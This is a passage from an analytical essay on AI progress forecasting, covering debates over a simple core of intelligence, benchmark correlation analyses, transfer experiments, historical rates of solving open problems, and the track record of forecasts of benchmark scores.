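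Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, made a bold version of this argument in 2025. He describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and is repeated across about 100 million small units. The genome has to hold the instructions for building the brain, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which would mean that one method covers nearly everything in the table.

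Byrnes doesn't think large language models have this core or ever will. He thinks somebody will eventually find a very different learning algorithm, which might reach human level on a single gaming graphics card. But he can't say what that algorithm is, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. He compares the search to proving the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics whose proof might be short and elegant but still hard to find. So even if Byrnes is right that only one method is missing, finding it could take decades.

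The genome's small size is also weaker evidence for a simple brain design than it looks. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, or about 750 megabytes. That is small compared with a large language model, but even 1% of it could hold more than a million words of instructions. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argues that the brain's design probably reflects hundreds of millions of decisions optimised by evolution, even allowing for DNA that builds the rest of the body or does nothing useful. The cerebellum and the basal ganglia also matter for learning, and their structures are quite different from that of the cortex. A uniform cortex would therefore be good evidence that one method can solve many problems, but not that it is enough on its own.

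### The lesson from the history of AI

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) draws a similar conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He argues that general methods that use ever cheaper computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Many chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a machine relying on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, though the program also learned by playing against itself. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced methods that looked for edges or cylinders.

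According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

Search and learning are families of methods, so Sutton's examples don't show that just two methods can solve many problems. The search that beat Kasparov at chess was not enough for Go, which has far more possible moves. Researchers succeeded at Go only after they combined search with deep learning in a new way. If a description must be specific enough for a competent team to build from it to count as a single method, Sutton's four examples involve at least four methods. His history is good evidence that AI doesn't need a separate theory of every subject, but weaker evidence about how many inventions are left.

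Language tasks are a clearer example of problems that share a solution. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how models trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

### What Amodei came to believe

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 list and now heads Anthropic, soon went much further than Karnofsky. He set out what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis in an internal document that he dates to 2017. He said he still believes it in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

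The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter very little. Amodei remembers listing seven things that do matter: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, how long training lasts, a training goal that keeps working at larger scale, and two technical measures that keep the numbers in the network stable. His two examples of such a goal are predicting the next piece of text and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward.

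If Amodei is right, researchers may already have all the methods they need. He worked on the original list, so his opinion is informed, but the business of his company, Anthropic, depends on scaling.

Amodei's main evidence is that language models generalised better after training on broader data. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well to other text, while GPT-2 learned from a much wider range of web pages and did generalise well. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, and it roughly continued the pattern although it had not been trained on that task. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise similarly as companies extend it from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks.

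Patel was not convinced, and asked why companies build separate practice environments to teach models particular office programs if the models will soon be able to learn on the job. Amodei replied that the aim is to provide enough variety for models to generalise, not to teach them every skill. He admitted it is puzzling that models need so much more text than people do, but guessed that it doesn't matter. He also had a little doubt about tasks that are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

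Patel suggested that Sutton would draw the opposite conclusion, because if language models had the core of human learning, they wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and special environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. So people who agree that general methods win can still disagree about whether anyone has found the right one.

### The case for many small pieces

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence has a simple core. He argues in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that academics like to reduce their subjects to simple essences. He says living things and industrial economies instead progress through "lots of little things", and that intelligence is probably more like them. He interprets research on human origins as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain.

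Byrnes and Hanson both try to explain why people are so different from chimpanzees despite having similar brains. Byrnes thinks a general algorithm explains it, and Hanson thinks several small changes do. They could both be right if chimpanzees already had most of the algorithm and a few modest changes let people make much better use of it.

Hanson also distinguishes "lumpiness" in innovation from lumpiness in tasks. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he argues that innovation rarely comes in big lumps, and says the engineer Eric Drexler makes a similar argument about tasks. The distinction matters here because many small innovations can improve the same method. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. By early 2025, 21 successive changes had cut the time about fifteenfold, each making training about 14% faster on average.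 This looks like Hanson's view of progress, but all 21 changes improved a single method.

Hanson says he would like to see examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved performance. Deep learning's result in the 2012 ImageNet contest is a candidate, because the field made roughly three years of progress in one year. People could debate whether that lump was big or modest.

The uneven abilities of current AI give some support to the case for special methods. The economist Joshua Gans points out, in a January 2026 paper described by Econlib, that a system can answer one question very well and then be confidently wrong about another that is worded only slightly differently. Leading models have similar trouble reading clocks. This unevenness shows that models' skills transfer less freely than a person's would, but not that reading clocks needs a new method, since more pictures of clocks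 might be enough.

### Perfect solutions to single problems

In *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen imagines that researchers have completely solved one class of problem, so that a perfect solver is as routine as a sorting program. He then asks what else they could do with that solver.

Nielsen starts with a program that can always name what is in a picture. It might still be unable to mark where each object begins and ends. Even a program that could do that for still pictures might fail on video, because it has to recognise the same object from one frame to the next, even after something has passed in front of it. He had seen programs designed for still pictures lose and regain objects from frame to frame.

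His other example is a program that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly. It might need to understand the mathematics deeply, but it couldn't necessarily answer questions or prove theorems, because it would only be able to use its understanding for translation. He therefore doubts that any narrow problem is "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would give researchers general AI as a by-product.

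Language models have since removed much of the difficulty in the mathematics example. The same model can translate a proof, answer questions about it and attempt a new one, because all three tasks use text as input and output. Researchers built such models by giving them a much broader task, not by perfecting translation. This is consistent with Nielsen's conclusion.

Anyone who hopes to shorten the list of open problems by solving them in order can't count on one solution settling another. A perfect solution to planning might do nothing for continual learning if researchers designed it only for planning. A method is more likely to help with several problems if it applies to almost any kind of data, but we can't identify such methods from the names of the problems.

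### What benchmark scores have in common

Researchers have tried to measure overlap using benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. If many tests depend on a single ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the rest. Psychologists have found this pattern in people since 1904.

The usual technique is principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The second accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

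*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 language models from 21 families on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first principal component, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Within a family, each tenfold increase in training computation raised the first component by about the same amount.

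Epoch AI later analysed a more varied set of benchmarks, all from 2023 or later, and found that the first component accounted for about half the variation. The second was small and only borderline significant. It mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weak at vision and advanced mathematics, from the others. The remaining components looked like noise.

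In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks on different subjects as between benchmarks on the same subject.

### How many abilities the scores suggest

A simple formula turns these results into an effective number of dimensions, or roughly how many independent abilities the scores seem to reflect. Each component has an eigenvalue, λ, which is the amount of variation it accounts for. The effective number is

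(Σλ)² / Σλ².

With ten benchmarks on a common scale, the eigenvalues add up to 10. If one component accounts for all the variation, the effective number is 10² / 10² = 1. If all ten components are equally important, each eigenvalue is 1 and the effective number is 10² / 10 = 10.

Suppose instead that every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8. Then the eigenvalues are:

- first component: 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2
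- each of the other nine: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

Their squares add up to 8.2² + 9 × 0.2² = 67.6, so the effective number is 100 / 67.6, or about 1.5. Adding more benchmarks hardly changes this. For n benchmarks with pairwise correlation r, the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r²), which approaches 1/r² as n grows. At a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand benchmarks would have an effective number below 1.6.

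We can also set an upper limit on the effective number in the published studies. If the first component accounts for a share p of the variation, the limit is 1/p², which is about 1.6 for the models that Ruan and colleagues studied and about 4 for Epoch AI's newer set.

It is tempting to conclude that one or two methods would cover all the problems that the benchmarks represent. That doesn't follow.

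### Why the scores can mislead

Suppose ten skills have nothing in common, and each needs its own method, data and team of researchers. Customers want all ten, so companies improve all of them every year. A model's score on each skill is the general level for its year plus a random difference specific to that skill. If the general level has four times the variance of the specific differences, the correlation between scores on any two skills is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The effective number is again about 1.5, although the companies needed ten methods.

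If we compare only models from the same year, they all have the same general level, so the correlation drops to 0 and the effective number rises to 10, even though the skills and methods are the same as before.

Epoch AI calls a world like this "contingent", as opposed to a "deep" world in which a single underlying ability makes a model better at everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

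Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time from the scores of 19 models on the same five benchmarks. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. He then analysed how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date. With the trend removed, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the effective number rose from 1.23 to 1.61.

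Most of the common factor therefore remained, which counts against the most extreme version of the contingent world. But 19 models is a small sample, and models released in the same month can be trained with very different amounts of computation and data. A model trained with ten times the computation may do better on all five tests even if the tests require separate skills. Models also learn from much of the same text, which could produce a common factor too. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare models released at the same time, with similar computation but different training data.

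Even then, the method would have a more basic flaw. It can detect overlap only among problems that some models have at least partly solved, but a forecaster needs to know about the others. If every model scores zero on a test, there is no variation for a component to account for, and the correlation with other tests is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both failed the long-term memory test completely, so it can't affect the effective number for those two models, however important memory is.

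### Training on one skill and testing others

Experiments can avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers can train a model on one skill, leave everything else unchanged, and see which other skills improve.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training made it better at coding, but didn't help on every other task.

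To find out why, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after the maths training, and used a language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies across its 16 answers, while the trained model used only one. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was not among the original model's 16 answers to the same question, but the original model might have used some of those strategies given more attempts.

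Their explanation is that training mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. The model then gets better at other tasks that need those strategies and worse at tasks that need strategies it now neglects. On this view, two subjects with very different names may need the same strategies, while two that look similar may not.

Other experiments give mixed results. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that training on maths brought only marginal gains in code and science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 reasoning models, only some of which were better at other subjects as well as maths. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their skills much better than models trained to imitate worked solutions. The training method can therefore affect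 how much two problems overlap.

These results are evidence against easy transfer, but weaker evidence against Karnofsky's premise. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), researchers trained models on a simple, even mixture of six subjects. The models improved in all six, with little sign that the subjects interfered with one another. The same method worked for each subject, provided the researchers supplied suitable tasks for it. The experiments also don't refute Amodei, who expects transfer only when training is much broader than this.

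If the same methods work for many skills, but learning one skill does little to improve the others, companies can keep improving AI at many things without another breakthrough, but they have to pay for data and computation for each one. Epoch AI expects broad progress in that case for as long as investment keeps growing. That progress would not extend to problems where more practice tasks don't help. For instance, a model whose parameters stay fixed after release won't learn lasting lessons from its work just because its developers trained it on more subjects beforehand.

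## Whether the solution of a single problem can be forecast

Continual learning is on most of the recent lists of open problems, and more practice tasks don't seem to solve it. If it needs a new method, anyone forecasting when very capable AI will arrive has to forecast when someone will find that method. Karnofsky avoided this by claiming only that no problem clearly required decades of work. Other forecasters have given dates for single problems and tests, and enough of those dates have passed to check their accuracy.

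### A score, a method or the end of a limitation

A forecast about continual learning could predict a benchmark score, such as the highest score any model will get by December 2027 on a fixed test of remembering new facts. It could predict the development of a method that lets a model keep learning without losing old skills. Or it could predict when the limitation itself will be overcome, so that an AI doing office work learns the job over several months, as a new employee does.

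Test scores are the easiest to forecast. The current score is known, earlier scores are often on record, and the test's rules determine whether a forecast was right. A forecaster can do quite well just by extending the past trend.

Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend to predict when a method will be discovered, because nobody can measure partial progress towards an idea. Researchers also tend to recognise an important method only after other people have used it. Papers have dates, so people can at least date the discovery afterwards, though they may disagree about which paper counts.

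The end of a limitation is the hardest to judge, because people may never agree that it has happened. One firm might accept an assistant that keeps good notes, while another wants one that improves at its work every week. Whether a limitation has ended also depends on price, reliability and whether anyone uses the system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of 277 experts and of other forecasters, asked, for example, what share of the expert panel would agree, by the end of 2030, that each of several weaknesses was still a serious limitation of the best AI. Respondents therefore had to predict the panel's future opinion as well as the technology.

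Another question in the same survey was when AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. A proof is about as clear an outcome as science offers, but the word "assist" makes this one vague again. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster calls the wording "highly subjective", even though five expert mathematicians would rule on it. (A superforecaster is a generalist with a strong record of past forecasts.)

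### Mitchell's nine problems

Tom Mitchell listed nine open problems in 2006, long enough ago to check which have been solved. In *Four of Mitchell's open problems are closed*, Leech (2025) counts four as completely solved. He says himself that his standard is loose, since it treats a problem as closed if the field went from having no working system to having practical ones. The last column below applies a stricter standard, which requires an answer to the question Mitchell asked.

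| Mitchell's question | Leech's verdict | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Can unlabelled data help supervised learning? | solved | solved |
| How can learning one task help with related tasks? | solved | partly solved |
| How are learning algorithms related, and which should people use when? | some progress | open |
| What is the best strategy for learners that collect their own data? | minor progress | open |
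| To what degree can we have both privacy and data mining? | solved | partly solved |
| Can we build never-ending learners? | unsolved | open |
| Can machine learning help explain human learning? | minor progress | open |
| Can we design programming languages with machine learning built in? | some progress | open |
| Will computer perception merge with machine learning? | solved | solved |

Practical systems carry over what they learn from one task to another, but researchers can't reliably predict when this will help, as the mixed results of training models on maths show. The privacy question is one of degree, and the answer varies from case to case, because the usual techniques protect people by adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. That leaves two problems closed under the strict standard.

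A generous judge could instead count five. Mitchell helped build NELL, a program that had been reading the web around the clock since January 2010. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell and Gupta, 2018) reports that NELL had collected 120 million beliefs, such as that people serve tea with biscuits, and that its reading kept improving. Whether NELL solves the problem depends on whether Mitchell was asking about a program that never stops learning or one that can learn almost anything.

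Leech also notes that one problem has become less important without anyone solving it. Researchers worry less about which learning algorithm to choose because most of them now use the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. A forecast of when someone would solve that problem would have missed this change.

We can turn these counts into a rough rate. Suppose every open problem has the same constant chance h of closing each year. After t years, the share still open is e^(−ht). With five of nine open after about 18 years:

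- h = ln(9/5) / 18 ≈ 0.033, or about 3.3% a year
- half-life = ln 2 / h ≈ 21 years

The half-life is the time in which half of the problems close. It is about 50 years if a judge counts only two problems as closed, and about 15 if the judge counts five. The judge's standard can therefore change the estimate more than threefold, before accounting for chance.

Chance adds much more uncertainty. If four of nine independent problems close, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from about 14% to 79%. The half-life could then be anywhere from 8 to 85 years. The chance that a given problem closes within ten years could be anywhere from 8% to 58%, a range so wide that almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

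Even this interval is too narrow, because the problems weren't independent. Leech cites the same two language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, as part of the solution to each of the first two problems, so the nine questions provide fewer than nine separate pieces of evidence. The solutions are also hard to date in hindsight. For unlabelled data, Leech cites work from 2013, 2018 and 2019, so a forecast of 2013 could be judged exactly right or six years early.

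### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics offers more cases, and a proof usually settles whether a problem is closed. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020.

Some of the conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would make conjectures look easier than they are. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard technique that counts each open conjecture up to its current age. Suppose mathematicians prove two of ten conjectures after 50 years, leaving 80% open. Three others are only 60 years old, so they drop out of the count at that age. If mathematicians prove one of the remaining five after 100 years, the estimated share still open is 80% × 4/5 = 64%.

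The resulting curve closely fits a constant yearly chance of a conjecture being solved, with a half-life of 117 years. The chance is about 0.6% a year, or 6% in ten years. If it is constant, a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be solved next year as a new one.

Bergal warns that the sample is biased. People may remember old conjectures better if they were eventually solved, which would make the estimated half-life too short. They may also remember unusually hard ones better, which would make it too long. The end of the curve is based on few cases.

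The Millennium Prize Problems give a similar figure. Mathematicians solved one of the seven in the first 25 years, which implies a half-life of about 112 years. This estimate comes from a single solution, so the agreement is only weak evidence. Several of the more sceptical respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey relied on this record, while the more optimistic ones mostly ignored it or argued that AI had made it less relevant. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially assisting with one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

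Bergal suggests using the conjectures as a starting point for forecasting open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that the two are alike. One difference is that AI researchers need only something that works, not a proof, and can run thousands of experiments to find it. Another is that they have far more money than mathematicians. The half-life of 21 years from Mitchell's list may reflect these advantages, but the estimate is so uncertain that it could also be due to luck.

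### Whether the old rates still hold

A historical rate is useful only if the future resembles the past, and AI now does some of the research. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published in August 2026, examines whether the pace of discovery has changed since the start of that year. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warns that mistakes probably remain.

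The clearest change is in computer security. Researchers disclosed 6 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025, and 39 by 5 August 2026. AI systems found at least 18 of the 39.

The evidence from mathematics is weaker. In 2026, AI helped to resolve three items on well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list. A person working with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, found a counterexample to the conjecture in three or more dimensions. The other two results addressed problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100, though one settled only half of a problem.

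Green's list shows how hard it is to detect a change in the rate at which problems are solved. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians resolved 13 of its 101 scored items, a little under two a year, for a half-life of about 35 years. In roughly the next eight months they resolved or half-resolved three more, two of them with AI. But even if the rate had not changed, chance alone would produce three or more in eight months about one time in eight.

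Paul Erdős left a much longer list of problems, and the number solved with AI has risen very quickly, although METR could date the solutions only roughly. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by its Astra model, including solutions to three Erdős problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems himself, told the magazine that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

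METR found no clear acceleration in the efficiency of algorithms, which is closer to AI research itself. It examined seven series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the strength of a chess program and an exponent that measures how many steps it takes to multiply large tables of numbers. The exponent fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024, so a forecast that extended the early trend would have been badly wrong.

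METR suggests several reasons for the difference between fields. People may have spent far more on searching for security flaws, some problems may suit language models better, and AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. The last possibility matters most here, since a company might not publish a new method for continual learning. METR also points out that problems measured by a single number usually have answers that are easy to check. A counterexample can be checked quickly, but checking that a system learns well over a year of work takes about a year. The old rates may therefore be out of date for problems like the Jacobian conjecture but still reasonable for problems like continual learning.

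### The record on benchmarks

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the three advisors behind Karnofsky's unpublished list, has done some of the most useful work on forecasting scores. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasts of scores on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The benchmarks were MATH, which contains maths contest problems; MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exams on many subjects; a test of recognising what happens in videos; and a test of naming pictures altered to fool the model.

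Forecasters expected the top MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. The MATH score came from Google's Minerva model, which Google published on the last day that counted. If Google had published it a day later, the forecasters might have looked too optimistic. A benchmark score can therefore depend on when a single system arrives, just as a forecast about methods does.

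Forecasters learned from this. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the next year's results fell comfortably within his predicted ranges. The median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was even too high, at 76.3% against an actual 69.6%. Steinhardt had also written down his reasons in advance, so he could check whether he had been right by accident. He had named most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models usually also learn from more data.

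The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters. It asked for probabilities, which show how unexpected each result was. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the actual outcome on MATH a 9.3% chance and experts 21.4%; on MMLU, 7.2% and 25%; and on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, 20.1% and 43.5%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

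Across all 38 questions that the institute could score, including those on climate and weapons, individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about things that change slowly. However, such a formula is of little use when a score has been close to zero since the test began.

By 2025, some forecasters were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. Experts expected 14% in 2026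 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the set has only 15 problems, so a few solutions account for what looks like a five-year error. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a forecast of METR's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

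| Forecast | Benchmark | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, June 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, June 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind, June 2022 | recognising events in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Hypermind, June 2022 | naming altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Metaculus, June 2023 | MATH | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| Survey of 421 people, end of 2025 | RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
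| Survey of 421 people, end of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey of 421 people, end of 2025 | Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Survey of 421 people, end of 2025 | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Survey of 421 people, end of 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Expert panel, end of 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 14% | at least 33% |
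| Expert panel, end of 2026 | METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

Apart from the last row, which is still open, six forecasts were too low, three were too high and two were nearly exact. The largest errors were all underestimates.

Scores on two harder tests rose even faster. The best score on Tier 4, FrontierMath's most difficult section, was about 5% when it came out in July 2025. Sceptics on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel soon cited its low scores as a reason to doubt that AI would help with a Millennium Prize Problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the ARC puzzles, the best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC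 Prize Foundation, also reports a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same day, using software features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of its work. A forecast of 90% would have been right or badly wrong depending on which software the question allowed.

### Where forecasters were too optimistic

Forecasters also sometimes expect too much of AI. In 2016, John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years, but they fell far short of that. Much of the delay came from making the cars reliable in rare situations like the ones Newman describes.

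The test with altered pictures in Steinhardt's contest also measured reliability, and it was the only one of the four where progress fell short of the forecast. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

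These examples suggest that forecasts tend to be too early when a product must be reliable in almost every case, or when somebody has to build expensive equipment first. Both conditions may apply to household robots, but the second hardly applies to a new learning algorithm. The examples also fit the broader claim that people underestimate AI on tests and overestimate technology in the world, but that claim is weaker, because the examples are few and revenue is an exception. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

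Being good at forecasting benchmark scores also doesn't seem to make people better at the larger question. In the 2025 survey, those who expected very capable AI by 2030 forecast the scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no significant correlation between accuracy on its short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how relevant those scores are to the remaining problems.

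### Asking AI models to forecast science

AI models have read far more research than any person, so they might be better at predicting it. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from eight disciplines, all made public between January 2024 and March 2026. Most are single published findings, much narrower than a breakthrough such as deep learning.

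Wu and colleagues turned the advances into 17,429 questions of four kinds. A model had to predict whether an advance would happen by a certain date, choose from four options the approach that would lead to it, propose an approach itself, or predict the month in which the result would appear. A separate AI program removed questions that were vague or gave away the answer, and people checked a sample of its decisions. The results below are for advances that came after each model's training data ended.

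| Task | Result from guessing | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 50% | 45% to 53% |
| Which of four approaches will work? | 25% | 43% to 79% |
| Propose an approach (marks out of 10) | – | 3.3 to 5.0 |
| When will it appear? | – | 5 to 36 months too late on average |

On the first task, a program that always answered "no" would have scored 57%, better than any of the models. GPT-5.4 was the best at choosing an approach. When it had to propose one, its ideas were often feasible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what scientists eventually did. In one example, Wu and colleagues asked when researchers would find a certain kind of drug that strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without making fentanyl's side effects worse. GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029, but the result had appeared in December 2025.

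The models were therefore much better at recognising a good approach than at predicting whether or when it would succeed. Searching the web for earlier research improved their forecasts but did not remove the problem.

The test may make the models look worse at forecasting than they are. They did about as badly on yes-or-no questions about advances from before their training data ended, which required no foresight. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on those too. Part of the difficulty must therefore be knowing or recalling exact findings, or telling a true claim from a slightly altered one.

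The late dates are also partly a result of how the researchers chose the advances, all of which had happened by March 2026. If there were a hundred possible discoveries, each equally likely to come in any of the next ten years, a sensible forecaster would say "about five years" for each. But a test held after two years would include only the early ones, so the forecaster would look much too slow on nearly all of them. The same caution applies to people who collect surprising AI successes, since unsolved problems don't make the news.

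Other researchers have had more success with an easier target. They build a network of scientific concepts, connecting two concepts when papers discuss them together, and a program predicts which unconnected pairs will become connected. According to *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026), such programs could already compare a pair that later became connected with one that didn't, and rate the first higher more than 90% of the time.

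This falls short of predicting discoveries, partly because most pairs never become connected. Suppose one pair in a thousand does, and a program flags 80% of those pairs along with 15% of the others. Out of 100,000 pairs, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag about 15,000. Even a correct prediction would mean only that researchers will write about, say, continual learning and sleep in the same papers, not that the combination will work.

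## From a count of problems to a date

A forecaster who knew how long open problems usually take to solve would still need a way to combine those times into a date. The date depends on how many problems there are, whether researchers can work on them at the same time, and how hard the hardest one is. Forecasters have published several models that spell out such assumptions, and their median dates for some form of very capable AI range from 2027 to beyond the year 3000.

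### Problems in a queue and problems side by side

Suppose an open problem takes 7 years to solve on average (an illustrative figure), and researchers have the same chance of solving it every year. The chance that it stays open for 20 years is e^(−20/7), or about 6%, so researchers have about a 94% chance of solving it in that time.

Now suppose there are several such problems, and researchers must solve each one before starting the next. The number they solve in 20 years then follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 20/7, or about 2.9. They have a 5.7% chance of solving none, a 16.4% chance of solving exactly one and a 23.4% chance of solving exactly two, which leaves a 54% chance of solving at least three.

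If separate teams can work on all the problems from the start, and one team's luck doesn't affect another's, the chances multiply. For three problems, that gives 0.943 × 0.943 × 0.943, or about 84%.

| Number of problems | Chance of solving all in 20 years, one after another | Chance of solving all in 20 years, side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 54% | 84% |
| 5 | 16% | 74% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 55% |

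If each problem takes 7 years on average, ten problems solved one after another take an average of 70 years. Worked on at the same time, they take 7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) years, or about 20.5. The total is much smaller because ten teams working at once produce their first solution after about eight months on average, and only the wait for the last remaining problem averages the full 7 years.

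But working on the problems side by side requires more people. Suppose the field has a fixed number of researchers, who split evenly among the open problems and regroup whenever they solve one. If half as many people are half as likely to solve a problem in a given year, the chances are exactly the same as for the queue. So solving ten problems side by side is much quicker only if the field has enough people to staff all ten properly.

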